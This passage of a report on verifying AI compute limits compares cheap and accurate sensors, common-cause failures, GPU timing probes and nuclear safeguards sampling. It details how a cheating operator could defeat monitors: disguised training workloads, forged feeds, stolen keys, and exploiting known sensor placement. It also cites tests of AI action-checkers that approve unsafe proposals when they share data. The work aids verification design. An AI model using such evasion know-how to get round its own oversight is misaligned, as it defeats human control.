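In the thousand-rack example, the cheap sensors reached a detection probability of 0.97 because the hidden workload had to get past ten of them, each with an independent 30% chance of flagging it. If a workload that gets past one sensor gets past them all, that probability falls to 0.30. The hundred good monitors have a 0.65 chance of covering at least one of the ten racks and a sensitivity of 0.95, so under the same assumption their detection probability falls only from 0.63 to 0.62. They are then more likely than the cheap sensors to detect the workload, even though each sensor is as sensitive as before.

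Real sensors probably lie between these extremes. They may share noise, which makes their readings rise and fall together, or share a weakness, which lets one cause defeat them all.

### Noise that sensors share

Suppose n sensors all observe the hidden workload. Each has the same gap Δ between its average readings and the same standard deviation σ, and the noise in any two has a correlation of ρ. Adding the readings gives a gap of nΔ and a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the noise they share. Dividing the squared gap by the variance gives the squared separation of the total:

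d′² · n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent sensors would give d′² · n, so n correlated sensors carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, ten sensors are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2, and a thousand to 9.9. Adding more sensors can't raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ, which is ten in this case.

Correlated noise greatly weakens the case for pooling cheap sensors. A combined test on the ten hidden racks detects the workload with probability 0.98 if the noise is independent, but only 0.66 if the correlation between sensors is ρ = 0.1. At that correlation, matching the separation of one $10,000 monitor takes 20 cheap sensors instead of seven, so they are worth buying only if they cost less than about $500 each, rather than $1,450. Above a correlation of about 0.145, no number of cheap sensors can match the monitor.

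The verifier can sometimes subtract shared noise. If a change in the cooling shifts all thousand readings together, the hall's average captures most of that change, because the ten hidden racks barely affect the average. Subtracting the average at ρ = 0.1 leaves a pooled separation of 6.0, slightly better than the 5.7 for uncorrelated sensors. This doesn't work if only the ten hidden racks share the noise, for instance because they all run the same declared job. A correlation measured across the whole hall is therefore of little use until the verifier knows which racks share the noise.

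Correlation can also differ between pairs of sensors. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2006) studied sensors along a line and assumed that correlation fell with distance. They fixed the total radio power per unit of length, so placing sensors closer together left each with a weaker transmitter. When the signal was known, many weak sensors always detected it better than a few strong ones, whatever the correlation, although the gain levelled off. When the signal itself varied at random, there was a best density, and adding sensors beyond it made detection worse.

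The difference comes from how the central computer combines the messages. It adds them when the signal is known, so the transmission noise averages out. When the signal is random, it squares them, so the noise can't cancel and eventually limits how many sensors are useful. This limit doesn't directly apply to a wired data centre, which has little transmission noise. The more useful lesson, from Chamberland and Veeravalli's later review, is that correlation makes detection worse but doesn't necessarily change which design is best.

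### One cause that defeats every sensor

Let γ be the probability that one cause defeats every sensor of a type. The cause might be a disguise that makes training look permitted, a forged data feed, a stolen signing key or an error in the software that analyses the readings. If D is the detection probability when the sensors work, then

detection probability = (1 − γ) · D

which can't exceed 1 − γ, however many sensors the verifier buys. With γ = 0.5, the cheap system falls from about 0.97 to 0.49, below the good monitors' 0.63 if the same cause doesn't affect them. The two systems are equal at γ = 0.35. All these figures use the original false-alarm rates, which favour the cheap sensors.

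Monitoring for longer reduces the effect of noise, but not the risk that all the sensors fail together. If the verifier moved the good monitors at random every day, detection would be almost certain within a month, but the cheap sensors would still have a one in two chance of missing everything.

Nobody has measured γ for a real monitoring system. The telemetry classifier's poor results on some unseen disguises show that γ could be large, but a failure rate averaged over disguises doesn't measure it, because the prover chooses which disguise to use. If the prover cheats only after a successful rehearsal, γ is the verifier's estimate of how likely the prover is to have found a disguise that works, and the chance of catching the cheating that does occur may be close to zero. The remaining deterrent is the prover's doubt about whether the rehearsal matched the real system.

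Baker and colleagues note that when a prover commits several small violations, the chance of catching at least one depends on how correlated the detections are. With two violations that each have a 30% chance of detection, the verifier has a 51% chance of catching at least one if the detections are independent, but only a 30% chance if both violations rely on the same disguise and are caught or missed together.

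### Buying more than one type

The verifier can spend the same $1 million on several types of cheap sensor. In the table, every type has the original price and sensitivity, each type fails independently with γ = 0.5, and the good monitors never fail together.

| What the verifier buys | If no type fails | If each cheap type may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cheap sensors of one type | 0.97 | 0.49 |
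| Two types, 500 of each, in hidden positions | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Three types, a third of the racks each, in hidden positions | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Two types, 500 of each, in positions the prover knows | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 500 cheap sensors and 50 good monitors, in hidden positions | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 100 good monitors | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Two sensor types in hidden positions do better than one because a prover that can defeat one type can still be caught by the other on half the racks. But if the prover knows which type is where, it moves the workload to racks whose sensors it can defeat. It then needs only one of the two types to fail, and the verifier is worse off than with a single type. Identical housings could prevent this. The verifier could also put both types on every rack, which would raise the detection probability to 0.74 but cost $2 million.

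When γ = 0.5, spending half the budget on good monitors and the rest on cheap sensors gives about the same result as spending it all on good monitors. A verifier that considers common failure less likely than that should therefore prefer the mixture.

### Testing for independence

These gains depend on the types failing independently. If β is the probability that the second type fails when the first has failed, a common cause defeats both with probability γ · β. With γ = 0.5 and both types on every rack, detection can reach 0.75 if β = 0.5, but only 0.55 if β = 0.9.

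To estimate β for a pair of instruments such as chip telemetry and current probes, testers could collect disguises that defeat the telemetry and try them unchanged on the probes. If the probes caught all of 20 such disguises, the verifier could be 95% confident that β was below about 14% for disguises of that kind. The verifier should also let the testers design disguises against both instruments at once, because a prover would do the same.

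The verifier can find out where the dependence comes from by changing one component at a time. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) did this with AI models that check a proposed action before a system carries it out. Two checks had to approve each action, and the experiment counted how many unsafe proposals passed both:

| What differed between the two checks | Unsafe proposals approved |
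|---|---|
| Neither the AI model nor the data source | 74.2% |
| The AI model | 62.9% |
| The data source | 33.3% |
| Both | 22.9% |

A separate source of data helped much more than a separate model. When the shared data were out of date, replacing the source for one check cut approvals by two different models from 81.7% to 7.3%. When all the sources were degraded, different models with different sources still approved 41.4%. By analogy, running two classifiers on the same telemetry would probably add less than comparing the telemetry with a separate measurement. However, nobody has run the equivalent test on chip sensors.

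Systems that look very different can still share an assumption. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that checked figures from a satellite catalogue. They used different programming languages and data structures, and agreed on seven published counts. Three of the counts were wrong, one more than four times too high, because both programs misread the catalogue's status codes in the same way. The paper recommends listing every definition that two checks share and comparing each with the original source. This can fail too, since the paper's own first correction still misread two codes.

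For compute monitors, the list would include calibration values, clocks, the map of which sensor covers which rack, and the recordings used to train the classifiers to recognize training runs. If the prover supplied the map, two excellent sensors could both be monitoring the wrong rack.

Separate design teams don't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They compared 48 versions of one program, which five AI coding agents had written using 23 models and three programming languages. Diversity helped, but the versions still shared many failures. A verifier should therefore test whether sensors from different suppliers fail independently.

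### Accurate monitors can share a flaw

Good monitors can also fail together. If they too have a 50% chance of common failure, their detection probability falls from 0.63 to 0.32, and the cheap sensors are ahead again at 0.49. The comparison depends on the difference between the two values of γ, and the more expensive devices don't necessarily have the lower one. A few identical taps from one supplier may all contain the same faulty chip, and losing one tap reduces coverage far more than losing one rack sensor.

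Defenders of accurate monitors reply that a few devices are easier to duplicate and guard. Suppose each tap on a link has a 10% chance of being compromised independently, and there is a 2% chance of a flaw that compromises them all. The chance that every tap is compromised is then 11.8% with one tap, 3.0% with two, 2.1% with three and 2.0% with four. The fourth tap adds so little that the money would be better spent on removing the common flaw.

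Cankaya therefore wants the redundant devices to come from separate supply chains and to share little code or architecture. In the trusted cluster, the prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply a computer. All three computers would receive the same inputs, and no result would leave the cluster until they agreed. To cheat, the prover would have to make the taps produce false hashes plausible enough to survive later checks, because the verifier would notice if a tap were switched off and its hashes stopped arriving.

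Cheap sensors can also be of different types and come from different suppliers. Their supporters can argue that anyone physically tampering with them has to reach many sensors, while a few taps are obvious targets. That argument doesn't apply to a disguise or a software flaw, which can defeat ten thousand sensors as easily as ten.

Adding a different kind of evidence may guard against tap failures better than adding another tap. Cankaya suggests supplementing the taps, which record data in transit, with memory challenges, in which the verifier asks a machine about data it should be storing and times the answer. The cheapest version would modify the existing taps to send the challenges, but the challenges would then share the taps' failures. A separate probe for every server would be more independent but more expensive.

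### What protects a reading

Between a sensor and the verifier, a prover has several opportunities to interfere, and each safeguard closes only some of them.

- A digital signature shows that nobody has altered a reading since the sensor signed it. It doesn't show that the sensor measured the right thing.
- Verified start-up software identifies the program the sensor is running, but can't correct a mistake in it.
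- A tamper-evident housing shows that somebody has opened the device, provided an inspector looks.
- Cameras and access records show who came near the device and when.
- Inspectors can take randomly chosen devices to a laboratory, which may reveal changes that a seal would miss.

The electronic safeguards can be a common cause of failure. Chips of the same model use the same security design, so a method that extracts a key from one may work on all of them. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in Intel and AMD processors meant to keep software safe from the machine's owner. They also cite practical, low-cost attacks on Nvidia's version, whose stated protection doesn't cover advanced physical attacks.

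Cankaya therefore proposes using seals and signing keys only as additional layers. The parties would continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the cabling of the taps, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch. They would randomly inspect seals and simple optical parts.

### Probes that trust neither server nor chip

Monfared and colleagues avoid the need for trusted readings by timing computations on the chip. In February 2026 they reported tests of four of these timing probes on two Nvidia chips, the older T4 and the H100, while the chips were also running language models.

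One probe has the chip search for a number whose hash is below a set limit. The search took an average of 19 seconds on an otherwise idle T4, 33 seconds while a small language model was also running, and 52 seconds with a larger one. The search depends on luck, so its times vary greatly. Averaging 20 searches to reduce this variation would take over six minutes even on an idle chip.

Another probe requires a long series of calculations, each of which needs the previous result. Its timing is much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds around a mean of 5.2. The delay depended on which parts of the chip a model used, so a larger model did not always cause a longer delay. A model using 12 gigabytes of memory raised the time from 5.1 to 6.0 seconds, while one using 9 gigabytes raised it to 9.3.

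The researchers used large matrix multiplications to test the units that do most AI calculations. On the H100, the average time rose from 2.3 seconds with no model running to 4.7 seconds while a model with 72 billion weights was running.

The fourth probe fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data and queries it at unpredictable times. If the operator has moved the data to the server's slower memory to make room for something else, the response takes over 350 milliseconds longer. The largest model didn't fit in the H100's memory alongside the random data, and the delay revealed it. This probe hardly slowed the declared work or used extra power, unlike the other three when they ran continuously. But it occupied nearly two thirds of the chip's 96 gigabytes of memory, a large loss for an operator who bought the chip to run large models.

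The tests show that the probes respond to activity, but not how well they would detect cheating. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds, so there are no false-alarm or detection rates to put into the formulas. They don't claim that the probes can resist every adversary. The tests ran only inference, so the delays don't show whether a probe can recognise training. An optional fingerprint based on rounding can distinguish one model of GPU from another, but not two chips of the same model, so it can't prove which chip answered.

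The probes could still be useful alongside telemetry, but a verifier would first have to test both against the same disguises to learn whether those that defeat one also defeat the other.

### Paying for protection

The prices in the thousand-rack example already include protection. Suppose a secure housing, its key and its upkeep cost more than those prices include, by the same amount for every device. The amounts below are assumptions, and the budget is still $1 million.

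| Extra protection per device | Good monitors: number and detection | Cheap sensors: number and detection |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100, 0.63 | 1,000, 0.97 |
| $2,000 | 83, 0.56 | 333, 0.65 |
| $5,000 | 66, 0.48 | 166, 0.40 |

An extra $2,000 per device adds a fifth to the price of a good monitor but triples the price of a cheap sensor. The two types give equal sensitivity per dollar when the extra cost is about $3,150. Above that, good monitors are the better buy, even without any common failure. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of the whole retrofit below 10% of the value of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a $30,000 chip, 1% is $300, which has to cover the sensor, its protection and everything else. For a rack of 36 such chips, 1% is $10,800, so it is easier to afford a well-protected device for each rack than for each chip.

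Protection that covers a whole site removes this advantage. If the verifier spends $200,000 on guards, cameras and access control, it can buy either 80 good monitors or 800 cheap sensors with the rest. The detection probability is 0.55 with the monitors and 0.94 with the sensors. Both are lower than before, but the ranking is the same because the shared cost doesn't depend on the number of devices.

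Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes protection of this kind. Chips can already provide evidence of their identity and software, but the technology is still a patchwork. Aarne would extend it across the data centre and add tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view and access controls they can verify. Much of this still needs development, and governments can't write it into an agreement until there are precise standards.

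Site-wide protection can also introduce a new common cause of failure. One corrupt guard team or compromised camera system could expose every sensor in the building, so the verifier has to include this risk when estimating γ. Separate guard teams and camera suppliers would reduce the risk, at a cost that is also per site rather than per sensor.

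## How nuclear monitoring divided its budget

Two nuclear organisations have for decades divided their budgets between cheap instruments and accurate ones, but nobody has yet done this with a real budget for monitoring AI compute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that detects underground explosions.

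### How many containers to measure

IAEA inspectors can't measure every item a state declares, so they measure a random sample. They first decide how much missing material would matter and how likely they must be to notice the loss. The safeguards glossary that the IAEA published in 2022 then gives the sample size as

n = N · (1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

where N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the violation, and d is the smallest number of items the cheater would have to falsify.

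A random sample of n of N items misses all d falsified ones with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d, as with monitors placed at random on racks. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the rule.

Suppose a store has 200 containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. A cheater would have to empty at least eight containers, so d = 8 and β = 0.1. The formula gives 50.02, which rounds up to 51. An exact calculation, in which inspectors never draw the same container twice, gives 50. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the IAEA's formula never adds more than three extra items to the sample in the cases that matter for safeguards.

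With 400 containers and the same eight falsified, the inspectors would have to measure 101. In the earlier calculation, the total number of computing records didn't affect the sample size because the violation was a fixed share of them. Here the violation is a fixed amount, which is harder to find in a larger store.

### Small thefts and large ones

Measuring 51 containers is enough only if the instrument can detect the missing plutonium. The quickest test in an IAEA manual (1982) is to tip a container and judge whether it weighs about the right amount. The manual suggests that this would reveal a container more than half empty. A cheater who knows this can take slightly less than half of the plutonium from each of about 16 containers, and inspectors could then tip all 200 without finding anything wrong.

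The IAEA's guide to its equipment describes three grades of measurement. Item counts and simple radiation checks reveal missing items. Weighing, neutron counting and gamma-ray measurements are accurate to within a few per cent, so they can reveal that part of an item is missing. Laboratory analysis is typically accurate to better than 1% and can reveal small losses, but inspectors have to take samples and send them to a laboratory.

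The 1982 manual reuses the formula for thefts that the quick test would miss. It assumes an instrument may miss any loss smaller than four times its standard error, so a neutron counter with a standard error of 2.5% could miss a loss of up to 10%. The table applies this reasoning to the 200 containers.

| Taken from each container | Containers falsified | Cheapest instrument that finds it | Containers to measure |
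|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8 | Quick test | 51 |
| Just under half | About 16 | Neutron counter | 27 |
| Just under a tenth | About 80 | Laboratory analysis | 6 |

A cheater who takes less from each container has to falsify more of them, so the inspectors need fewer of the expensive measurements to find a falsified one. Even a cheater who spreads the theft evenly across all 200 containers in this store has to take 4% from each to get 8 kg, which a laboratory accurate to better than 1% would detect.

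Neither the quick tests nor the laboratory would be enough alone. If the inspectors only sent samples from six containers to the laboratory, they would have just a 22% chance of catching a cheater who emptied eight containers. With only quick tests, they would never catch a cheater who took a little from each container.

The three samples can overlap, since a better instrument also finds larger losses. The IAEA calls this a nested plan, which uses as few of the most precise measurements as possible. Of the 51 containers, six would go to laboratory analysis, 21 to the neutron counter and 24 to the quick test. At invented prices of $2,000, $200 and $20 each, the visit would cost about $16,700, compared with $102,000 for laboratory analysis of all 51.

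Making the cheap instrument more accurate would also save money. If the neutron counter's error were half as large, it would miss only losses below 5%. The cheater would then have to falsify about 160 containers to escape it, so three laboratory analyses would be enough instead of six, saving $5,400 a visit.

The manual's examples show the same pattern. For 12,000 items of uranium, the calculation gives 470 quick tests and 96 accurate measurements. For 360 items containing plutonium, it gives 48 quick tests and only three accurate measurements, because the quick instrument used on them misses very little.

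### Splitting a theft between stores

A cheater could also take 4 kg from each of two stores. If the inspectors sample each store so that they would miss a theft of 8 kg only 10% of the time, they would miss a theft of 4 kg about 32% of the time (the square root of 10%). The cheater has to escape detection at both stores, and the probability of that is again about 10% (0.32 × 0.32).

The 1982 manual shows that this works for any split. Stealing a share s of the total goes undetected with probability β^s, and multiplying these probabilities over all the stores gives β, because the shares add up to one. In an example with seven groups of uranium items and β = 0.05, the manual divides a theft of 1,500 kg in three different ways. The chance of going undetected in a single group was sometimes above 80%, but the chance across all seven was between 4.3% and 4.9%.

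Splitting a violation across several sites doesn't help the cheater as long as the inspectors pay for a full sample at every site. The same is true of training runs spread over several data centres.

### Where more accuracy stops helping

Plants that process plutonium in bulk are harder to monitor than a store of containers. Inspectors compare the material that came in with what went out and what is left, and the IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. A cheater can therefore take material without changing any records and hope that the loss looks like measurement error.

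As with power meters, repeating a measurement doesn't remove a steady bias, which the IAEA calls systematic error. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* allow a systematic error of 0.2% for one laboratory method under the best conditions in a heavily shielded room. Suppose a plant processes 4,000 kg of plutonium a year and an error of this size doesn't cancel between the measurements of what comes in and what goes out. The uncertainty is then 8 kg, which is also the amount inspectors want to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would detect a theft of 8 kg about 9% of the time. Like the building's power meter, the plant's accounts cover everything but leave too much variation unexplained.

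A better laboratory helps little when most of the error comes from taking the sample. The target values include an uncertainty of 10% for sampling dirty plutonium scrap, because one scoop may differ greatly from the next. Most laboratory methods for plutonium add less than 0.5%, so eliminating that error would hardly change the total uncertainty.

The IAEA saves money by avoiding unnecessary repeat measurements. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can seal it, and an intact seal on a later visit shows that nobody has opened it. In 2009, the agency checked about 28,000 seals and analysed 539 laboratory samples. The American Nuclear Society more recently counted 24,800 installed seals, 1,563 cameras, 1,097 non-destructive measuring systems and 487 samples of nuclear material. These are numbers of devices and samples, not costs, but they show how much the IAEA relies on cheap instruments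 to keep its best measurements valid for longer.

### Arrays and extra stations

The test-ban network has to detect explosions among the natural vibrations of the ground. CTBTO's *Seismic monitoring* describes 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request. Many of the auxiliary stations already existed and needed only an upgrade.

About 60% of the primary stations are arrays, with nine to 25 sensors spread over several kilometres or more. Most auxiliary stations have a single sensor that records movement in three directions. According to the CTBTO, single-sensor stations are more cost-effective but often less accurate.

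An array is one good monitor made from many simple sensors. Its computers adjust the readings for the time a wave takes to cross the site, then add them. If the noise at each sensor is independent, nine sensors can detect a wave one third as high as the smallest that a single sensor can detect. This lowers the detection threshold by about 0.5 on the magnitude scale, where each whole unit is a tenfold change in wave height. Twenty-five sensors would lower it by 0.7, but by only about 0.4 if the noise at any two sensors had a correlation of 0.1. The differences in arrival time also show the wave's direction and speed, which help to identify its source.

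The extra stations add much less to detection. The average worldwide detection threshold, calculated from background noise at each station, is about magnitude 4.0 with the primary stations alone, and adding the auxiliary stations lowers it only slightly. The threshold also differs between the northern and southern hemispheres, so the location of a new station matters more than the total number of stations.

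The network's real performance is less certain than its calculated performance. *Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability* (2025) notes that estimates of the primary network's capability have so far come from theoretical methods, and proposes using the signals that stations have reported instead. *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009), from the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, used ten years of recorded events to estimate the detection thresholds of individual stations.

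The auxiliary stations are more useful after the primary network has detected an event. The organisation then retrieves their data, which governments can use to decide what caused the event, according to the US National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Analysts have to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, several thousand of which exceed magnitude 4 each year. The network may therefore detect some explosions that are too small for it to identify as explosions. The National Academies add that the detection and identification thresholds can be the same if analysts have calibrated their tests for the region.

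Detection thresholds can also guide spending on repairs. *Determination of the detection threshold of CTBTO seismological network* (2025) proposes software that would redraw the map of thresholds within seconds whenever a station goes offline. The CTBTO could then start with the station whose loss had weakened detection most. A verifier with hundreds of rack sensors could rank its repairs the same way if it could calculate how each failure affected the detection probability.

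### Three inspections or seven

Instruments can't determine how much doubt a government should accept. War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, describes a dispute over this from early 1963. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspections would settle some doubtful cases, but they would also give the other side a chance to spy.

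Both numbers were political judgements. The two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work and how the treaty should be worded. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

An example with invented figures illustrates the difference between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose there are 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and an inspection always recognises a test. The probability of catching at least one test is 0.28 with three inspections chosen at random and 0.55 with seven. If better instruments cut the suspicious tremors to 20, including all five tests, three inspections would give a probability of 0.60. Better sensors can therefore make up for fewer inspections, but they don't determine what probability is high enough.

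The IAEA makes the same decision whenever it chooses β. Its glossary lists 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 as common levels of desired detection probability. For the 200 containers, these require 6, 17 and 51 measurements. An AI agreement that specified only the instruments would leave this choice open, and the parties could later disagree about whether the verifier was doing enough.

### How far the comparison holds for computing

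Graded measurement should work for computing too. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that rough energy readings may reveal only large violations, so these readings could serve as the quick test. Inspectors would then rerun a sample of jobs to look for violations the readings miss.

The weakness for AI compute is that nobody knows how much the cheap readings will miss next year. In nuclear monitoring, the physical signals stay the same. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at 186 kiloelectronvolts, and no operator can change that. The sample-size formula in the 2022 glossary is also the same as in the 1982 manual. By contrast, a computer operator can change the software in an afternoon, and the best new disguise cut the telemetry classifier's detection rate to 6%.

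In the nuclear example, replacing an instrument that misses losses of up to a tenth with one that misses losses of up to half raised the number of accurate measurements needed from 6 to 27. A new disguise could similarly raise the number of reruns. The verifier would have to keep testing its sensors against new disguises and increase the sample when they started missing more, so its budget would need spare money for reruns.

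Better algorithms may also reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, whereas an amount of plutonium that is enough for a weapon today will still be enough in ten years. Suppose a site keeps 10,000 records of equal size and a forbidden run would take up 100 of them. The formula gives a sample of 228 records for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If better algorithms reduce the run to ten records, the sample rises to 2,057. An agreement would need a way to revise its computation limit and pay for the extra checks.

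A container of plutonium also stays where it is until an inspector arrives, whereas a computation is over once the chips start other work. The verifier can sample past work only if something recorded it at the time. Hashes partly solve this problem. A hash of a model's weights can serve some of the purposes of a seal, because a verifier who has tested the model once can check the hash later to see whether the weights have changed.

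Most IAEA measurements only need to show whether declared material is still there, so nuclear accounting is a better guide to a cap on computation than to a ban on certain uses. War on the Rocks cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missiles in silos, which are easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. It places AI data centres between the two because they are large industrial sites that use a lot of power, but the same chips may do commercial, scientific and military work.

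Nuclear operators can also cheat by falsifying their records. The IAEA's glossary warns that unverified records of waste and other losses can help a cheater adjust the amount of material unaccounted for. A prover could do much the same by exaggerating how much computing its declared jobs used. In both cases, the verifier has to check the entries that explain missing material or computing as carefully as the other entries.

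Secrecy is a larger problem for computing than for nuclear monitoring. A container's weight reveals little about the rest of a country's nuclear programme, but according to War on the Rocks, a series of even very general reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Better analysis could later extract more from the same reports. A prover may therefore accept a cheap sensor only if the verifier deletes the sensor's readings after a fixed time, which would prevent the verifier from rechecking them with an improved classifier.
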